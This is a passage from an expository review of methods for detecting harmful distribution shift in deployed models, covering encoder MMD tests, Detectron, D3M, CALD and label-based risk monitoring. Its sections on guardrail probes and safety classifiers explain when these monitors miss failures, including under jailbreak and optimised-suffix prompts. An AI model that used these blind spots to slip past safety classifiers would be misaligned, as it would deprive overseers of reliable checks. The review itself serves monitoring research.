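Separating these explanations would require shifts that are equally conspicuous but differ in how much they hurt the model's performance. Much of the material already exists. According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the artificial flares, raindrops and objects were edited into labelled Cityscapes photographs, so researchers can compare a model's performance on the same scene before and after an edit. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds artificial rain of adjustable intensity. Heavier rain generally reduced mIoU, but the size of the drop depended on the segmentation model and the method of drawing the rain.

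Researchers could match harmless and harmful edits that people find equally noticeable, then check which ones the encoder scores as more unusual. If the encoder responds only to the size of a change, matched edits should get similar scores whatever their effect on the driving model. If shared properties matter, the harmful edits should score as more unusual, by a wider margin with some encoders than with others. If the link came from the choice of test cases, it should weaken or vanish once those cases include enough harmless edits.

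The experiment should also include several driving models. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested 40 models trained only on Cityscapes and found that their Cityscapes scores did not predict which would do best at night.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a control similar to this one, but without an encoder. Its monitor rejects an aerial photograph if the brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme. The researchers altered 2,212 images of runways at three strengths and recorded whether a runway detector was right about each image the monitor rejected. This follows the advice in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they discard.

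| Images | Detector wrong | Monitor rejects | Detector wrong among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 31% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 25% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 95% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 82% |

Medium fog raised the detector's error rate by six points and quadrupled the number of images the monitor rejected. Medium frosted blur raised the error rate by 18 points but barely increased rejections. On unaltered images and in fog, the detector was about as likely to be wrong on rejected images as on the rest, so rejecting the same number at random would have worked nearly as well. If the test had included only unaltered images and strong noise, the monitor would have looked like an excellent guide to errors.

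Dario and colleagues accept the many rejections in fog and noise because such conditions are rare in practice. That may be reasonable for a landing aircraft with a pilot ready to take over, but an operator who must investigate every alarm would need a better way to identify the ones that matter. Repeating the experiment with embeddings from Grounding DINO or CLIP in place of the four image properties would test whether a good encoder provides one.

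## Failures that leave the inputs looking the same

Frosted blur changed the photographs and nearly doubled the runway detector's error rate, yet the monitor hardly reacted. A deployed model can also get worse when its inputs don't change at all, because someone updates the software that processes them or because the correct answers change. An encoder that receives only the inputs can't detect these failures.

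### Noise in a safety classifier's features

Developers often screen text for toxic or dangerous content with a small classifier that reads a language model's embeddings. These embeddings are the deployed model's own features, not the output of a separate monitoring encoder. If the developer updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the meaning of the numbers the classifier receives may change.

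In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models, with every embedding scaled to length 1. Without changing the test comments or their labels, they then disturbed the embeddings by adding random noise, adding one fixed vector or rotating them. With noise of standard deviation 0.02 in each coordinate, the AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8.

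The disturbance was much larger than the turn of about 1° that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a typical length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. They also report a collapse after adding the same fixed vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain. A fixed vector adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, should barely change.

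They ran no two-sample tests, so the monitor behaviour described here is inferred from their set-up. A separate, frozen encoder would receive the same comments as before, so a test on its embeddings would raise an alarm only at the chance rate of 5%. An MMD test on the classifier's own features would almost certainly raise an alarm, because the noise vectors are more than half as long as the embeddings.

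The softmax test should respond too. In a two-class model, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so the average can fall by 0.12 only if the distributions of predicted probabilities differ by at least 0.12 at some value. With 2,000 comments in each sample, the size of the study's test set, a gap of about 0.04 triggers an alarm. Sahoo and colleagues warn that monitoring average confidence will not reliably reveal such failures. That may be true of the average alone, but a test on the whole distribution would have detected this one. It would not have shown that the AUC had fallen to 0.50.

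### Real updates, same prompts

Real updates do less damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear classifiers on the internal features of two language models, updated the models and retested the classifiers on the same inputs. *Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Retraining the classifiers on the updated features recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information was mostly still present but encoded differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 8 to 10 AUC points after fine-tuning another model, and no comparable loss from quantisation alone.

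A stable AUC does not guarantee that the classifier still works as intended, because a deployed classifier also has a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the language model with a publicly released successor. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The classifier also caught more harmful prompts, 79.1% instead of 39.6%, so whether the update made the classifier worse depends on the measure. After a later Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

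Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a standard normal distribution, so 1% of them exceed a threshold of 2.33. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, benign or harmful, about 15% of benign prompts will exceed that threshold. The AUC stays the same, as with the sharper X-rays earlier.

Shire and Kim compared checks that use stored prompts and need no new labels. One check estimates the change in the false-positive rate from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the benign scores before and after the update:

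$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_{\mathrm{after}})/\sigma_{\mathrm{after}}\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_{\mathrm{before}})/\sigma_{\mathrm{before}}\big)},$$

where $T$ is the threshold. In the example, $G$ is about 15. They counted an update as damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, and the check raises an alarm when $G$ crosses the same limits. The table covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

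| Check on stored prompts | Damaging updates flagged | Other updates cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate ($G$) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of benign prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the softmax test applied in another setting. It flagged nearly all the damaging updates, but also almost half of the others. Shire and Kim did not test an outside encoder, but a frozen one would produce exactly the same embeddings before and after the update, because the stored prompts do not change.

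#### Mismatched versions and server bugs

Swapping the network that supplies a classifier's features can do far more damage. Tessera summarises a year of satellite measurements of each 10-metre square of land as an embedding of 128 numbers. In *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, Yang and Feng (2026) trained a land-cover classifier on version 2 embeddings and then gave it version 1.1 embeddings of the same places in the same year. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 6.1%, and the software gave no warning because both versions have 128 numbers. A simple conversion between versions brought accuracy back to 91.7%.

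Yang and Feng compared two such conversions at new sites. One produced embeddings closer to true version 2 embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 against 0.88, but its accuracy was lower, at 59.7% against 78.4%. Here too, the size of a change in the features is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. Incompatibility between versions is also a problem for commercial systems. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) warns that each new version of its embeddings may be incompatible with the last.

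Bugs can have a similar effect without a new model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that two bugs reduced the quality of some answers from its language model, Claude, in August and September 2025, one of them for a month. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports three bugs in all and adds that the problem at first looked like normal variation. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations had not captured the degradation. The bugs were in Anthropic's infrastructure, so an encoder test on users' prompts would not be expected to detect them.

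### When the correct answers change

Re-running stored inputs exposes a faulty update but not a concept shift, because in a concept shift the correct answers change while the model's outputs stay the same. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, created such a shift in simulated survey data. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict from 22 answers whether a person had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. Then they fitted a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that generates each answer from the answers that influence it plus random noise.

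In the original data, people whose mental health interfered with their work were much more likely to seek treatment. The researchers weakened only this link, in 20 equal steps, to half its original strength, as might happen if more people tried to help themselves. They simulated 500 people at each step. In the model, treatment doesn't influence any of the 22 answers, so the distribution of the inputs stayed the same by construction.

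The study used three kinds of monitor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which had an alert threshold of 0.1, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared individual answers, and PCA reconstruction error measured how well five principal components could rebuild each person's answers. In this table, the weakened feature is the answer about interference with work.

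| Link weakened by | Accuracy | Precision | Divergence, weakened feature | K–S p-value, weakened feature | PCA error | Largest divergence, all 22 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 0.004 | 0.56 | 0.205 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 0.148 |
| 25% | 77.1% | 70.7% | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
| 35% | 73.9% | 71.7% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
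| 50% | 70.2% | 68.8% | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.207 | 0.138 |

Accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points, and the AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.743. Neither the two tests on the weakened feature nor the PCA monitor raised an alarm at any step. The largest divergence across all 22 features exceeded the threshold at 14 of the 21 points, including the start. Lafrance and colleagues call these alerts sporadic and attribute them to sampling noise. But alerts at two thirds of the points, when the inputs never changed, mean the threshold was too low for 22 features and 500 people. An operator who saw those alerts during the decline might wrongly have concluded that the monitor had detected it.

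Age has a related problem, because its Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value stayed below 0.23 at all 21 points, including the start, and fell below 0.05 at several. Either the simulator generates slightly wrong ages or the reference sample was unusual by chance. In both cases, repeated comparisons with the same reference would keep producing alarms unrelated to drift.

Labels revealed the decline, but only if they came quickly. The simulation lasts about a month at 300 people a day. A check for a drop of more than five points in precision first raised an alarm at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. With labels a month late, it raised none before the simulation ended.

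The study used survey answers and no pretrained encoder, but its main result also holds for images, for the same reason that no unlabelled test could detect the flipped labels in the worked example. The 14 alerts and the size of the accuracy loss are specific to this survey and classifier. Outside a simulation, a concept shift may also change the inputs. For example, people who stopped seeking treatment might also answer the survey's other questions differently, and a test could detect that.

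Some weakened links do less damage. When Lafrance and colleagues weakened the influence of four other important features by up to half, precision never met their criterion for failure, which was staying below 70% for three steps in a row.

### Four safety classifiers and several shifts

When the inputs do change, a monitor's response time depends on both the classifier and the shift. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested four classifiers that score prompts for harm. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small networks, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. The table shows the average number of prompts from the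 new source that arrived before the alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Known jailbreak prompts | Prompts with optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

DeBERTa's monitor was the fastest on paraphrases and the slowest on prompts with optimised suffixes, strings of text computed to mislead a classifier. The delay measured on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to the delay on another. The strength of this interaction between classifier and prompt type is uncertain, because it accounts for 18.6% of the variation in delay among valid runs but only 2% to 3% when Leong fills in delays for the runs he had excluded for false alarms.

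The benchmark measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the new prompts are harmful and the reference prompts are harmless, so a classifier that works well triggers the alarm by correctly giving the new prompts higher scores. If a classifier missed every harmful prompt, it would score them like harmless ones, and the same test would not raise an alarm. A test on embeddings doesn't depend on the classifier's scores in this way. In a smaller comparison, an MMD test on each classifier's own features raised an alarm in all 120 streams, as soon as a full window of new prompts was available. Leong did not test a separate encoder.

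Live traffic would mix new prompts with ordinary ones. In a simulation with DeBERTa's scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed 20% of prompts to be new to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to respond. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code and creative writing, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

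### Three causes of silence

An encoder test can miss a failure because the inputs have not changed, because the encoder discards the change, or because the sample is too small to reveal it. Each cause needs a different check, illustrated here with the hospital's pneumonia classifier.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs have not changed | Run stored X-rays through the current software, and ask today's radiologists to label some of them again | The outputs differ from the archived ones, or the new labels differ from the old ones |
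| The encoder discards the change | Process the same raw images with the old and new scanner settings, and embed both versions | The deployed model's outputs differ within pairs, but the embeddings don't |
| The sample is too small | Repeat the test with more images | The test begins to raise alarms as the sample grows |

The hospital can use the matched pairs to distinguish unchanged inputs from a change that the encoder discards, because it knows that the two versions in each pair differ. More images alone wouldn't help, since the test would raise no alarm in either case. Comparing within pairs is also more sensitive than a two-sample test because it removes the variation between patients. If the embeddings differ slightly within pairs, the hospital can put the size of the difference into the power formula from the worked example to estimate how many images the test would need. If that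 number is larger than the hospital sees in a year, it matters little in practice whether the encoder discarded the change or the sample was too small.

There is plenty of evidence for the other two causes, but almost no direct evidence that an encoder has discarded a harmful change to a real deployed model's inputs. Such evidence would require a measured loss of performance, a known change in the inputs, and an outside encoder whose test detected no change even in a large sample. The closest results each lack at least one of these. The experiment with tiny marks in chest X-rays did not involve a deployed model that failed, and nobody measured the harm from the fog that DINOv2 mostly accepted or from the prevalence shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues' encoder tests missed.

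A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could take a classifier that detects small lung nodules, make the nodules in labelled X-rays fainter until the classifier's detection rate fell, then run MMD tests with several outside encoders on larger and larger samples.

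## Tests that ask the deployed model itself whether a shift is harmful

The result of a *disagreement test* depends on which model the hospital has deployed, unlike the result of an MMD test on an outside encoder's embeddings. A program trains a copy of the deployed model, or of just its last layer, to stay correct on labelled reference cases while disagreeing with the original on a new batch. If the copy can easily do both, the training data did little to determine the model's answers on the new batch.

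Suppose that pneumonia always appears in the reference X-rays as both a cloudy patch and a blurred heart border, so a model could rely on either sign and be equally accurate. At a new clinic, 30% of images have only one of the two signs. A copy of the model that relies on the other sign would still be right about the reference images and would agree with the original on further images from the old clinic, but it would disagree on 30% of the new clinic's images. The test raises an alarm because of this disagreement, but it doesn't show which sign is the right one. If the original relies on the right sign, its accuracy holds and the alarm is false.

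### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced a test of this kind, called Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). It works as follows:

1. The program records the deployed model's predicted class for every case in the new batch.
2. It trains a small group of copies to answer correctly on the original training data and to move probability away from the recorded classes on the new batch.
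3. It measures how often the copies contradict the original on that batch.
4. It does the same with reference batches, and raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is unusually high by comparison.

For the second step, the program minimises a *disagreement loss*. If there are $C$ classes, the original predicted $\hat y$ and the copy gives class $c$ a probability of $q(c)$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y}\ln q(c).$$

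Suppose the original model predicts pneumonia. A copy that assigns a probability of 0.8 to pneumonia and 0.1 to each of the other two classes has a loss of 2.30. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the loss falls to 0.80.

Detectron retrains the copies for every batch, so it needs the original training data for as long as the monitoring lasts. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose.

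### D3M: random draws instead of retraining

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. The last layer produces a mean and a spread for each logit instead of a single value. The model's official answer is the class with the highest average probability. For each case in a batch, the program draws random logits, converts them into probabilities and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. It calculates the share of these random answers that differ from the official ones, repeats the process many times and keeps the highest share. If three rounds give 4%, 7% and 5%, the batch scores 7%. The program raises an alarm if a new batch scores higher than, say, 95% of reference batches.

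Monitoring then takes little more than the model's ordinary predictions. However, a hospital can't add D3M to a finished product, because the developer has to build in the special layer. The score also depends heavily on the model's confidence. If the drawn probabilities give the official class 0.9, an answer sampled from those probabilities differs from it only 10% of the time, so confident errors like those on the pathology slides would hardly raise the score.

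Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table gives detection rates with 50 new cases at a 10% significance level.

| Test | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Pathology slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Softmax test | 46% | 12% | 87% |
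| Deep kernel MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs that researchers collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10, yet most classifiers are 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on it. The three tests that look only for change raised alarms about as often as expected by chance, while Detectron detected the shift in 83% of runs. D3M was less consistent, and its detection rate on the heart disease data had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

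Since all three shifts are harmful, the table doesn't measure false alarms. To measure those, Nguyen and colleagues used a model that predicts death within 14 days from hospital records. They trained it on records from before 2018, and its performance hardly changed over the following half-years. D3M raised few alarms in that period, while the other tests raised more. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and every method detected the shift, including those that test only for change.

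#### What the guarantees cover

The proofs concern an idealised D3M that searches through every alternative model with a low error on the reference data. They assume two classes and no concept shift. If none of these alternatives disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the reference data, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If one does, the number of new cases needed for detection grows in proportion to

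$$\frac{1}{(\xi-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest rise in disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is the deployed model's error rate on the reference data. With an error rate of 5%, a rise of 20 points takes four times as many cases to detect as a rise of 30 points, and a rise of 10 points or less has no guarantee.

In these proofs, "harmful" refers to disagreement, not to lost accuracy. A real loss of accuracy does imply more disagreement, because the true labelling rule, if the search includes it, is an alternative that disagrees with the deployed model more often than before. To infer a real loss from disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues require the disagreement rate to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the reference and new data. Disagreement is such an event, so its probability can't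 rise by more than $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the rate can rise by at most 10 points, but the proof requires more than 20. No real shift can meet that condition, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover every shift that leaves accuracy intact. The clinic with only one pneumonia sign per image could be an exception.

### CALD: how much the reference answers suffer

*When to Trust a PFN* adapts disagreement tests to tabular foundation models, in a method called CALD. These models are trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a labelled table and new rows, they predict the missing labels without further training. Krishnan co-authored the papers on Detectron, D3M and CALD, so much of the evidence for disagreement tests comes from one group.

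CALD retrains only the decoder, the model's last few layers. It uses 128 labelled reference rows, called the *anchor*, and a batch of 128 unlabelled rows. For 50 steps, it trains the decoder to answer correctly on the anchor and differently from before on the batch. It then measures the loss on the anchor and raises an alarm if that loss is unusually low. If the batch resembles the anchor, changing the answers on the batch also makes the answers on the anchor worse, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is different, the decoder can learn both tasks with less conflict, so the anchor loss can fall lower.

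Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the anchor loss and $g_e$ the gradient of the disagreement loss. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the anchor loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2+g_a\cdot g_e\right).$$

If $g_a=(1,0)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the anchor loss falls by only 0.02 for a familiar batch with $g_e=(-0.8,\,0.6)$, but by 0.1 for an unfamiliar batch with $g_e=(0,1)$, because that batch's gradient doesn't interfere with $g_a$.

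#### Sorting shifts into harmful and harmless

The study used 14 datasets, including medical records, census data, photographs and online comments. The researchers measured the accuracy of one model, TabPFN, before and after each shift and called the shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{1280}}=0.048,$$

or 4.8 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, chance alone would produce a larger drop between two samples of 1,280 rows at most 5% of the time. Seven shifts were above the limit and seven below.

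The limit depends on sample size, so "harmless" here means that 1,280 rows were too few to establish harm. With four times as many rows, the limit would be 2.4 points, and four of the seven shifts labeled harmless would count as harmful if their measured drops stayed the same. In one of those four, on photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%, which nearly doubles the error rate.

The next table gives the study's alarm rates, averaged over the seven datasets in each group. "Features" are the deployed model's own, taken just before the decoder, so the MMD row doesn't show how MMD performs on a separate encoder's embeddings. CALD has a row for each of two deployed models.

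| Monitor | Uses | Alarms, harmful shifts | Alarms, harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | Retrained decoder | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | Retrained decoder | 77% | 53% |
| Highest class probability | Outputs | 95% | 55% |
| Softmax test | Outputs | 88% | 53% |
| MMD | Features | 94% | 83% |
| Domain classifier | Features | 89% | 91% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | Features | 86% | 86% |
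| GradOrth (projection onto main reference directions) | Features | 76% | 36% |

Tests that look only for a change in the features detected nearly all the harmful shifts, but they also raised alarms for most of the harmless ones. If half of all shifts were harmful, 53% of MMD alarms would be for harmful shifts, compared with 69% of CALD alarms on TabICL. GradOrth also uses features, yet it raised the fewest false alarms of any test, though it missed about a quarter of the harmful shifts.

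CALD's advantage over the highest class probability is fragile because it comes from a single dataset, 1994 census records in which the shift is from men to women and accuracy rises from 82.0% to 91.4%. On that dataset, MMD, the softmax test and the highest class probability raised an alarm in every run, while CALD raised none. Without it, CALD on TabICL raises alarms about 50% of the time under harmless shifts, compared with 48% for the highest class probability, and the two detect harmful shifts at the same rate. CALD raised no alarm on the census data because the anchor loss clearly rose, and CALD responds only when it falls. The loss rose in all four cases with CALD's lowest false-alarm rates.

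#### Why some false alarms remain

The study gives an exact formula for the loss of accuracy under a shift:

$$\text{loss of accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(r-1)\,e\big],$$

where $e$ is 1 if the model is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right, and $r$ is how many times as common that case is in the current data. If a model misreads 100 of 1,000 reference images and the kinds it misreads become twice as common, accuracy falls by 10 points. If only the mix of the other 900 changes, accuracy stays the same, however much the features move. Without labels, a monitor has no way to know which images belong to which group.

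In the three-number example, a test that retrained only the last layer would correctly raise no alarm for the brighter images, but it would also miss the reversing scanner, because neither changes the distribution of the lesion feature.

CALD's main theorem is that the anchor loss ends up lower after a shift, but it applies only when the shift is so severe that the new cases' features are almost at right angles to the anchor's. The researchers checked this condition on ten datasets, and it failed on all of them, even on forest data where accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. The proof also relies on a conflict between gradients, which appeared in nine of the ten. In a simulation, small harmless shifts caused few alarms and larger harmless ones caused many, so CALD's alarms still depend on the size of a shift.

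For the main results, the researchers also chose the training step size separately for each dataset, using data they knew had shifted, which a hospital couldn't do. With a fixed step size, 50 reference batches and a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed is at most $0.05+1/51$, or about 7%.

In another experiment on TabPFN, with a fixed step size, CALD raised alarms for 80% of harmful shifts and 50% of harmless ones. Requiring the model's confidence to fall as well reduced these rates to 77% and 17%. Using the fall in confidence alone, which needs no retraining, raised alarms for 97% of harmful shifts and 24% of harmless ones. This simpler signal identified harm better on these datasets, but it would fail for a model that makes confident errors.

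### What a few labels add

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the deployed model's error rate directly. A second model labels most of the cases, and a small number of true labels corrects its mistakes:

$$\text{estimated error}=\tilde E_{\text{unlabelled}}+\big(E_{\text{labelled}}-\tilde E_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

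Here $E$ is the error rate measured with true labels, and $\tilde E$ is the rate measured with the second model's labels. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the second model on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 labelled ones, it disagrees with the second model 14 times but is wrong 20 times. The estimated error rate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%.

A poor second model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the second model's labels catch 12 of the 20 real errors, the standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the 100 true labels alone. Reaching the same precision with only true labels would take about 155 of them. The method also weights the second model's labels based on how useful they were at earlier steps.

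An alarm goes off when a lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper confidence limit on the reference error plus a chosen tolerance. The limits hold at all times simultaneously, so checking after every case doesn't add false alarms. This guarantee needs no assumption about the second model, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of current ones. It would not hold, for example, if a hospital labelled only patients who returned for follow-up.

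In the experiments, each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. When the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, the deployed model's error crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm before the experiment ended. For a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. With a fixed weight on the second model's labels, switching from a small model to a better one, GPT-4.1, reduced the average alarm time from 528 steps to 461.

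Most of the benefit therefore comes from the true labels. They tie the alarm to the model's performance, so a change that doesn't affect the error rate gives no reason for an alarm, and a concept shift that raises it can be detected. But waiting for labels delays detection. At five labelled X-rays a week, a delay of 160 steps would last 32 weeks. Averaging errors over the whole period since deployment adds to the delay. If a model has a 10% error rate for 400 steps and then jumps to 30%, its average error rate takes another 134 steps to exceed 15%, even with perfect measurement. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting drops in performance, not sudden, brief ones.

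### Costs, and when only an encoder is possible

| Method | Access needed | New labels | Work for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with MMD | Inputs | None | Embedding and shuffling |
| Softmax test | Predicted probabilities | None | Very little |
| Detectron | Weights, gradients and training data | None | Retraining several copies |
| D3M | A model built with the special last layer | None | Predictions and random draws |
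| CALD | Decoder weights, gradients and a labelled anchor | None | Up to 50 training steps |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | The model's answers and a second model | A few | Predictions from both models |

On an H100 GPU, CALD's 50 steps take 8.4 seconds per batch for TabPFN and 2.8 seconds for TabICL, while the simpler monitors in the same study take less than a second. The difference would hardly matter to a hospital with 200 cases a week, but a service that checked a million rows a day with TabPFN would need about 18 hours of GPU time. Ten steps kept at least 95% of the detection performance on most datasets and would cut that time to under four hours.

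None of the label-free methods in the table can detect a pure concept shift. In the CALD experiments, scrambling the correct labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but CALD's ability to tell the batches apart hardly changed on nine of ten datasets.

For most hospitals, access to the model is a greater obstacle than computing time. Hospitals cannot use Detectron or CALD with a sealed commercial product, and they can use D3M only if the vendor built it in. Prediction-powered monitoring still works with such a product, even one that returns only yes or no, as long as someone labels a random sample of cases. A separate encoder is the only option when the hospital has no access to the model's internals or outputs and no timely labels. This can happen before a product is switched on at a new site, when the hospital has its own images but the model has not processed them. It can also happen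 when a product shows its results on screen without storing them, which leaves no reference outputs for comparison.
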